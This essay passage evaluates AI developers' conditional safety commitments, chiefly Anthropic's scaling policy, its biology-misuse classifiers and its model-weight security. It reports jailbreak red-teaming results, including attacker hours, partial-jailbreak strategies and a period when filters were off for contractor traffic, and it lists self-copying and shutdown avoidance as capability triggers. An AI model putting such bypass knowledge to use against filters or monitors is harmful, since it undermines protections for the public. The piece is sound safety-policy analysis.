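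One reply is that the people who doubt the threshold may not be the ones who decide. If Karnofsky is right that the old policy worked mainly by making safeguards a known priority inside Anthropic, a sceptical manager would still have met resistance from colleagues for neglecting them. But this depends on the company's leaders taking the threshold seriously. If they doubted it, the commitment would probably produce little besides tests.

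The plan could also do some good if it includes lead times. A company that has written down that a safeguard takes 24 months to build can at least see when it must start. Transformer made a similar argument about legislation. It wanted the legal framework in place before a model crosses a tripwire, because a government that waits until then and takes another 24 months to pass a law may be too late.

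Critics also complain that companies put effort into testing for the threshold that should go into building the safeguard. Companies naturally staff testing first, because it is the only part of a commitment that applies from the first day. Testing is also necessary, since without it a developer wouldn't know when a safeguard was due. Karnofsky reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that as models have improved on the tests, companies have acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards rather than simply writing new tests, though he gives no figures.

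### Conditional rules or immediate ones

Habryka returned to the subject in a February 2026 comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow AI development directly and asking governments and companies for conditional promises. By his account, most of the field's resources went into the conditional plan. Organisations such as METR and Apollo, which also tests AI models, would supply the "ifs", and people inside companies and governments would write the "thens".

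Habryka thought this had been a huge waste. He argued that conditional policies have no meaningful effect "until a future trigger sets in", and that the plan had done more than any other decision to determine where people in AI safety worked. He later estimated that it absorbed around 60 per cent of talent and funding. He would have preferred those people to work for rules that bind immediately, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on building data centres.

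Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs or slowing AI down immediately, and more for rules based on testing and if-then commitments. He thought that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had changed how companies behaved and made further regulation easier. He also disputed the history, saying that the emphasis on testing came before if-then commitments, had attracted more resources "at pretty much every point in time", and had benefits that didn't depend on them. He thought most people in AI safety worked on neither testing nor if-then commitments.

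They also disagreed about which policies counted as evidence. Habryka said that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was the closest anyone had come to success, because it would have made developers directly liable for harm and did not depend on capability tests. But Transformer had described the same bill as one that would force companies to write if-then commitments and keep them. Both descriptions can be true, because a law can require a company to have a conditional policy and also make it liable from the first day. Legislators therefore don't have to choose between the two approaches, although campaigners with limited time may have to.

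The claim about talent is harder to settle. Habryka said that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around its policy. Karnofsky answered that this didn't sound remotely right, since the policy had given much of the work an organising framework but was not the reason for it. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the share and guessed that the policy was responsible for 15 to 20 per cent of Anthropic's work.

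Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another commenter listed more than a dozen who had been involved in AI safety in some way, and argued that they would probably have worked on a related project if METR had not existed. Nobody in the exchange could show what these people would otherwise have achieved.

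Habryka's main concern was government policy, so his criticism only partly applies to whether a company's own commitment makes it build safeguards. As a claim about companies, "no meaningful effect" is too strong. Anthropic said it had to hire much faster to prepare for ASL-3, well before it started using those safeguards. But ASL-3 was only a year or two away when Anthropic made its commitment, and Habryka's criticism is stronger against more distant triggers.

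In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, Michael Dickens suggests avoiding distant triggers by acting as if we had written our if-then commitments a few years ago, and carrying out whatever we would have promised then. He imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if an AI system shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or becomes agentic to some degree. He writes that models have since done all of these things or come close, so the pause is already due. He doesn't think it matters whether they have strictly met each condition, because he believes developers should act when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it definitely is.

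The exercise is a useful check on whether people have grown used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But a person in 2020 might have chosen a trigger that later proved harmless, and dropping it now could be a reasonable response to evidence. With hindsight, it is also easy to imagine a list of triggers that models have already met.

Dickens's proposal doesn't solve the problem of unspecified safeguards either. He says nobody knows which ones are appropriate, so he wants companies to stop development until safety researchers at least agree on what is needed and companies have fully put it in place. Missing safeguards would then have an immediate consequence for companies. But if a company can't be relied on to keep its own promise to pause, it is even less likely to pause without having made one.

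## Misuse filters for biological weapons: a threshold that was near

The best evidence for if-then commitments is Anthropic's filter against advice on biological weapons. When Anthropic made its commitment in September 2023, the trigger was only a year or two away, and the company did not yet have a reliable defence against jailbreaks.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), almost anyone could find and use a "universal jailbreak" at the time, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it expected that an amateur making a weapon would need weeks or months and dozens of questions, and couldn't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that extracts one fact would help such a person much less than a universal one.

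### How the filters work

The resulting safeguard is a set of separate language models that monitor the conversation and can cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes them.

1. **Written rules.** Researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is forbidden. Without the permitted list, the filters block too many harmless questions.
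2. **Synthetic training data.** A language model that has had no training in refusing writes questions and answers for every category on the list. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks.
3. **Two classifiers.** The input classifier reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a set limit.

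The company edits the rules and generates new examples to cover a new danger. The limit is a compromise, since a lower one stops more attacks but also blocks more students and scientists.

### Attacks on the early versions

In 2024 Anthropic invited 405 people, from 800 applicants, to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 183 actively took part. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a prize of up to $15,000. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and passed answers that contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. For most of the programme, participants could try again after learning which answers had passed, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have.

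Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's to count, no report contained more than five.

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the filters, not from training the model to refuse. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent of the time against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent.

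But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content and a smaller model as the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the research, reports that the filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

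People are better than machines at finding new attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week and challenged participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

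The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks. He wrote that an attack that works on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues answer this point with a simplified model in which a weapons project is a chain of steps. They assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60 per cent of the steps, like the most successful participant in the bounty, and only partial information for the rest. If a project has ten steps that each need a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

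That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the attacker needs help with every step. An attacker who needs help with only one would have a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer, so Willison's complaint is fair for attackers who already know most of what they need.

### Switching the filters on without proof

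Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the biology threshold to need only the older safeguards. But it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or over the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to apply the newer safeguards to its next top model whether or not tests showed that it had to. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards were required and to start finding their faults.

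That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025 with the filters running. It had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons tests, and some outside experts who tried it said it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but the company's policy required the filters as long as there was doubt.

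The filters were one part of the ASL-3 deployment standard, which covers misuse of a model by its users; a separate standard covers theft of the weights. Anthropic also used slower, more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks, offered bounties of up to $26,000 for universal ones, and paid outside firms to monitor forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It planned to fix many of the vulnerabilities it found within one to ten days. Scientists with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the filters. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic prioritized because of the potential consequences.

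The standard required Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them, without saying how robust. In its safeguards report, Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that a reader could reasonably ask for more, such as protection against less likely paths, but argued that the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic's reading is sensible and matches the problem it had described in 2023. But Anthropic decided how much robustness the standard required in the same report that declared the standard met, and a company that can do this is unlikely to miss its deadline.

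The most direct evidence would come from experiments in which novices do real laboratory work, but these are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) may be the randomised trial that Karnofsky mentioned. One group of novices had access to AI models and another had only the internet, and both attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

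AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were also hints of a benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of those with AI managed to grow cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without it.

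The benefit was much clearer in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, and that novices with AI often did about as well as experts. The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which a chatbot can describe but can't easily teach. A company would conclude that its model was dangerous if it relied on quizzes, but that it probably wasn't, or wasn't yet, if it relied on the laboratory trial.

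If Anthropic had kept the filters off until it had an answer, it would have run Claude Opus 4 without them for nine months. By the time it received an inconclusive result about models from mid-2025, it would have been selling Claude Opus 4.6. Testing can't keep up with models that change this quickly. Acting without proof meant wrongly refusing a small number of requests and moderately increasing computing costs, which was worth accepting to guard against even a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic. A developer would find it much harder to act without proof if the safeguard were more burdensome.

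### How strong the protection is

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka guessed that about ten hours of effort would jailbreak basically any model. He thought the filters would be a minor inconvenience to anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon, since the rest of the project would take far longer than that. He therefore found it odd that Karnofsky had listed them as a success. He accepted that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak, but thought attackers could get past the filters one question at a time.

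Other commenters disputed Habryka's evidence. His main example was a jailbreak for a chemical weapon, which the filters didn't cover at the time. A member of the team that had published the jailbreak confirmed the mistake, but added that they had later got past the biology filter too, in about 40 person-hours. They reported the vulnerability, which has since been patched, and didn't know how many others there might be. Another commenter replied that finding a jailbreak takes many attempts, and that monitoring can catch someone who keeps trying. Someone else asked whether the instructions would work, since a novice might get several wrong answers along with the right one without being able to tell which was right. Habryka said that he might be wrong and would think about it further.

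Newer tests give some idea of who is right. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in the early filters, partly because the output classifier judged each answer without seeing the question. They replaced the input classifier with one that reads the question and the answer together. To save money, they then added a first check that passes only suspicious conversations to this classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier.

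The table compares the versions. A "serious hole" is an attack that, on more than five of the eight test questions, got at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts by attackers | Serious holes found | Holes per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (early filters = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.07% |
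| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.04% |
| With a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.04% |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.05% |

The reduction in computing power the filters need is impressive. The gain in strength is less certain, because attackers made fewer attempts on the final version. At the early filters' rate, attackers would have found 3.7 serious holes on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none even against filters that had not improved. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with a first check that uses little computation, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

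The best test of Habryka's guess of ten hours is how long attackers actually took. In these trials, those who found a universal jailbreak for the early filters took 27 hours on average, and finding the one serious hole in the final version took 30. Together with the 50 hours in the public demonstration and about 40 for the later biology jailbreak, these figures suggest that ten hours is too low for a skilled attacker, but only by a factor of three to five. Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months, so a week of extra work won't stop the project if that person is good at jailbreaking.

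Most would-be attackers are probably less skilled than the people in these tests, who were often experienced and had a grader to tell them when an answer was right. Getting past the filters can also make the model less capable. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. The filters therefore seem to protect well against a novice who hopes to copy a jailbreak from the internet, but much less well against a patient expert.

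Anthropic's own assessment has become slightly less confident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's next report, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that by August the rating for biological risk was low but not negligible. He also noted that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than any of Anthropic's other sources, but he thought it was still far from the limit of what attackers could do.

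In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse of its models. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, reported that several of the incidents could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's monitoring caught these cases, but the number it missed is unknown.

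### What the policy caused

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without "something very much like the RSP". He says researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy pressured them to solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues gave earlier evidence for this in their 2025 paper, noting that they had done the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy.

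Karnofsky gives more weight to the coordination that followed. Besides the engineering, staff had to deal with annoyed customers and make sure the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved, and Karnofsky advised them on what the commitment required. His strong impression is that the policy led staff to prioritize a goal so unlike an ordinary business goal.

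The published safeguards report also created mild pressure against weakening safeguards, and this pressure doesn't depend on a threat to stop training. Karnofsky recalls that when somebody proposed to loosen a filter or grant an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

The policy got many departments to work on the filters, but their coordination had at least one very large gap. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. For eleven months it ran their conversations without the biology filters, and nobody noticed, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported from the August risk report. Thezvi explains that the traffic came from about 50,000 people and carried a label marking it as internal use. An attacker who had found this gap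 wouldn't have needed a jailbreak. Anthropic's main worry was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

Anthropic's two main rivals offer a rough comparison for judging whether it would have built the filters anyway. In February 2025, OpenAI warned in the safety report for its deep research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. It expected to cross its "high" threshold soon and was putting more into safeguards to prepare. In April it added a monitor for dangerous biology requests to its o3 and o4-mini models, although it had judged both to be below the threshold. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" in biology. Like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's filter also has two stages, though Cunningham and colleagues point out that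 its first stage looks for the topic of biology, while theirs looks for attempted jailbreaks.

Google DeepMind followed in August 2025. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of this kind, and the company added safeguards as a precaution while it investigated further. It has published less than the other two companies about how its safeguards work.

All three companies put special biology safeguards into use between April and August 2025. Anthropic's policy can't explain why its rivals did so, but they had their own frameworks with similar thresholds. OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument for if-then commitments especially well, because the company forecast that it would reach the threshold and started preparing beforehand. Google DeepMind's behaviour fits less well, because its first framework was the loosest of the three. Either a loose commitment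 was enough to make the company act, or it acted for some other reason.

There are plenty of other possible causes. The models of all three companies were improving at about the same time, and a company whose chatbot helped a terrorist would face lawsuits and public disgrace regardless of its framework. A company with equally good models and no framework would be a useful comparison. But the developers without one include DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, so a filter on its own website would not affect copies that other people run. Without a clean comparison, I can offer only a best guess. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's record makes it likely that Anthropic would have had some kind of biology filter by the end of 2025 even without its policy, but the policy probably made the filter come sooner and work better.

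The lead time was also shorter than advocates of early work assume. The research paper came sixteen months after the promise, and the filters went live four months later, but Karnofsky describes the research as relatively quick. A company that started late might have caught up on the science, though it would have had more trouble speeding up the work across departments, which he says was the harder part.

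Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified the effort. The filters make a few subjects very hard to misuse, and he wonders whether making a wider range of subjects somewhat harder to misuse would be better. He also concedes that the researchers might have done something more valuable with their time, but he leans towards thinking the project was worthwhile, because it was quick and produced something the company could use.

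## Protecting model weights: a requirement with two readings

The biology filters protect the public only while Anthropic controls every copy of the model. Anthropic noted in its May 2025 report on ASL-3 that someone who stole the weights could run them on other computers and hold the long, repeated conversations that the filters are meant to interrupt. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to prevent such theft, and Anthropic had to meet it, like the misuse standard, when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy's effect on security is harder to judge than its effect on the filters.

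Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids nearly all of that, but still needs the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Nobody can recall a model once it leaks, and RAND reported that a leading model had already leaked at least once, and perhaps twice.

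### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and set out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
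| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of defence, at least 5 per cent of staff on security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | Weights on isolated machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
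| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in use for customers, eight independent layers |

A layer is independent if it would hold even after all the others had failed. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Several of the necessary measures did not exist yet, and some of the work could take years.

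The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that promises to keep out states therefore has no agreed set of safeguards to build.

### What the ASL-3 standard asked for

The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". By 2025 it covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and untargeted state campaigns. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups of similar ability. This is close to SL3 in RAND's terms. Anthropic's first policy had also called for some defence against state-level attackers.

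Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet the standard. An employee who needs the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra review.

The effect on staffing is less clear than Karnofsky's account of rapid growth suggests. Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees on security. In 2024 it reported about 8 per cent and expected the share to grow, but in May 2025 it reported 5.2 per cent. On these figures, security's share of the workforce shrank as the deadline approached, though Anthropic may have counted differently the second time. The number of security staff very likely still rose, because the company was expanding quickly.

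The most unusual new control was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic calls an egress bandwidth control. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a list of planned ASL-3 security measures, ranging from fake model weights that would lure intruders to office sweeps for hidden devices. The list did not include transfer limits. Anthropic may have already planned them without disclosing them, or it may have added them in the seven months that followed.

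### Why a transfer limit helps

Model weights are far larger than most secrets. A thief can send a password out of a building in a fraction of a second over even the slowest connection, but the time needed to copy model weights is their size divided by the permitted transfer rate.

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes. A lower limit on transfer speed would give the company much longer to notice the copying.

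| Permitted transfer rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 3.2 kilobytes per second | 20 years |

If the security team needs a day to spot and block unusual traffic, any limit below about 23 megabytes per second lets the team stop the theft before it is complete. The company should leave a wide margin, though, because a thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs only a quarter of the time.

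The last row corresponds to RAND's suggestion for SL4, which caps outgoing data at perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For this model, that allows about 500 words of text a second. One machine might operate within that cap, but a data centre serving the public could not. RAND would let a company run many isolated setups, each with its own cap, but an attacker who got into twenty of them could assemble a full copy in a year. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

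When Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, it called the limits "preliminary" and gave no figure for them. It said it expected them to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. To set the limits, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems, and this already helped it detect and respond to intruders.

### What counted as success

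In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls the effect on security a mixture of success and failure. He credits the policy with prompting a concerted effort across the company and helping it build security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. He is less sure about the focus on model weights and transfer limits.

Part of the trouble was that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed that the standard didn't cover such people, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower bar even without the transfer limits. The limits were the company's most distinctive security project, but they probably didn't determine whether it met the standard on either reading.

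On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic adopted the easier reading. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised version excluded any insider who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request that access. These insiders are the people best placed to steal a model, but Anthropic called the revision minor and didn't say how many employees it affected.

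The change also matters for attacks from outside. RAND made insiders a central concern of SL3 partly because a criminal who takes over an employee's computer gains that employee's access. A company that isn't required to stop the employee might therefore fail to stop the criminal, although requiring a second person's approval helps against both. The timing suggests that Anthropic couldn't meet the stricter reading of the requirement by the deadline and so lowered the target, though it may only have written down what some of its staff had always understood.

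Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect a company against threats of all kinds. He accepts some of the blame because he had emphasised weights himself. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights strengthens his point. These insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and are much harder to contain than weights. A limit designed to slow the transfer of terabytes won't stop someone from taking a few pages of notes. A state with its own data centres might want the notes as much as the model, and ordinary security would help protect both.

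He still considers the transfer limits a "pretty good bet". That seems fair, since they are one of the few defences that could work after an intruder gets in. But a company under pressure to meet a standard for weights has less reason to ask whether weights are what it most needs to protect.

### The dispute over state-proof security

Staff and outsiders generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against state-backed thieves. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the company was aiming for this and would pause if it fell short. He repeatedly told them it was unachievable, because attackers had held the advantage for decades and practically no large computing project had ever kept out a determined state. By his account, employees dismissed the objection and told him to defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. He predicted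 that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it, which it did in February 2026.

Habryka thinks the promise also misled people outside the company. When people told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China could steal the weights. They replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing that, so it must be possible. He believes some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how far out of reach the goal was. His evidence is his memory of private conversations, but the argument for ambitious targets omits the risk that outsiders can mistake a target meant to put pressure on a company for a forecast of what it will achieve.

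Another commenter objected that the US government already uses Claude to process classified information, so strong protection must be possible. Anthropic does supply special versions that run on secret and top-secret clouds, and only people with security clearances can use them. But the company also keeps weights in data centres that have to be connected to the internet, and one person estimated in reply that shutting down the consumer product would cost it 99 per cent of its income. Others pointed out that states regularly steal classified information anyway.

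Even when he was promoting these policies, Karnofsky thought that state-proof security was out of reach if transformative AI came very soon. He supported naming it as a requirement because AI might progress more slowly, and because he expected companies to push back on anything they couldn't do. He also thought that agreeing that the goal was desirable would get people working towards it. He did not expect the requirement to become a unilateral promise that was very hard to revise.

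Some of that work has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for AI data centres. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and that the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, RAND's researchers proposed a national sprint towards SL5. Anthropic started its own experimental security projects in early 2026.

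Anthropic's promise probably did not start the work outside the company. A commenter who had discussed SL5 with many funders and policy researchers had never heard any of them mention the policy. The commenter credited RAND's report, which described the goal in detail but contained no promise that anyone would reach it, and the expectation that governments might one day insist on classified AI development.

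There is an indirect connection, though, because RAND designed its levels partly to fit policies like Anthropic's, which tied security to particular attackers but had no concrete plans for stopping them. RAND also consulted Clinton and thanked Karnofsky for his help. Its definitions seem to have prompted more work on security that can stop state attackers than the promise did.

If the requirement for state-proof security is read as having a deadline, it was probably set too late to meet. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. A five-year project would have had to start in early 2023 to be ready by early 2028, and Anthropic did not yet have a policy then.

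### What the promise added

AI companies would protect their weights to some extent without any safety policy, because a rival that stole them would get an expensive product for almost nothing. Most of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls look like the result of this commercial pressure. Anthropic says many of them follow the best practices of other security-conscious organisations, and it holds several standard security certificates that business customers often ask for. It had also publicly discussed the rule requiring a second person's approval in July 2023, two months before its first policy. Government customers add further pressure, as the special versions of Claude for classified work show.

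Companies face less commercial pressure to protect model weights where the public would bear most of the damage. A company loses money if a competitor copies its model, but it bears only part of the harm if a terrorist or a hostile state misuses one. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that companies therefore lack enough reason to reach SL5 on their own. A safety promise should make the most difference here, yet the ASL-3 standard left out targeted attacks by states, and before any higher standard took effect, Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause.

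The policy is more likely to have caused the transfer limits than any of the other controls. Anthropic describes them as more experimental than its other controls, they specifically protect weights, and Karnofsky is certain that the policy increased the effort put into them. The policy probably also made the security team grow sooner. These gains go beyond what customers and competitors would have demanded, but they are modest and mostly in defences against criminals.

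Outside estimates don't show that companies with safety policies have moved far beyond ordinary good practice. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. Neither source ranks individual companies, so Anthropic could be ahead of its rivals. Developers have good reason for not publishing the details that would show whether it is.

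Anthropic reported in February 2026 that staff with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour, and that stolen credentials should not work on sensitive systems from outside approved networks. Anthropic says the programme protects its weights against most attackers other than states. Although the company committed in May 2025 to strengthening its protections against insiders, the programme still excludes sophisticated insiders, along with states that use advanced methods, because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

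Meanwhile, attackers are improving, and RAND's researchers warn in their IFP essay that AI models will increasingly help poorly resourced adversaries. Both RAND and Anthropic define their standards by the attackers a company can stop, so a company that adds no new defences will gradually fall below a level it once met.

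## Higher capability levels: thresholds that were distant

Security against state attackers was part of ASL-4, the level of safeguards above the one Anthropic put into use in May 2025. When the company published its first policy, its models were at ASL-2, two levels below, and nobody had built a model that needed ASL-4. If distant triggers motivate little work, the effect should be visible in the work on ASL-4.

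### What ASL-4 and ASL-5 covered

In 2023, Anthropic offered only an early guess about ASL-4 models. It expected them to be more capable than the best humans in some dangerous areas but not in all of them, and it listed three signs that a model had reached this level:

- AI has become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- The model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, although people could still stop it with a focused effort.
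- The model's weights would be a massive boost to a malicious group that was developing AI.

Anthropic was also guessing at the safeguards. Stealing the model would have to be prohibitively expensive, even for a state helped by many employees and by the model itself. Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case", an argument from evidence that the model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Automated systems would monitor all use of the model, including by staff, and outside auditors would check the whole arrangement. Anthropic thought the security alone would probably take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". It published the sketch so it could start preparing as early as possible.

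ASL-5 was even less defined. The policy's table of levels has only an ellipsis for ASL-5 and above. Anthropic suggested only that a system might belong above ASL-4 if it could survive long term against concerted human resistance, or automate all of scientific research.

The gaps had a good reason. Anthropic was writing rules for systems that nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it", whereas the biosafety levels that inspired the scheme cover existing pathogens, so a laboratory can find out what it takes to contain them.

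### The promise to define each level in advance

Anthropic responded by promising to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. Christiano praised this rule.

Definitions of the higher levels came slowly. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the company as still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4. The company had added a threshold for models that could do AI research, but put off specifying the safeguards in detail until models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

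On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise. It explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in groups, so defining a whole level at a time "would add unnecessary complexity". Instead, it would reconsider its entire list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The same revision defined three thresholds beyond the one for ordinary biological weapons. The table shows them with the safeguards attached to each in May 2025.

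| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Help a team with the skills of new biology PhDs come close to a world-class state weapons team | ASL-4 expected, with details to follow in "a future update" |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case about misaligned goals |
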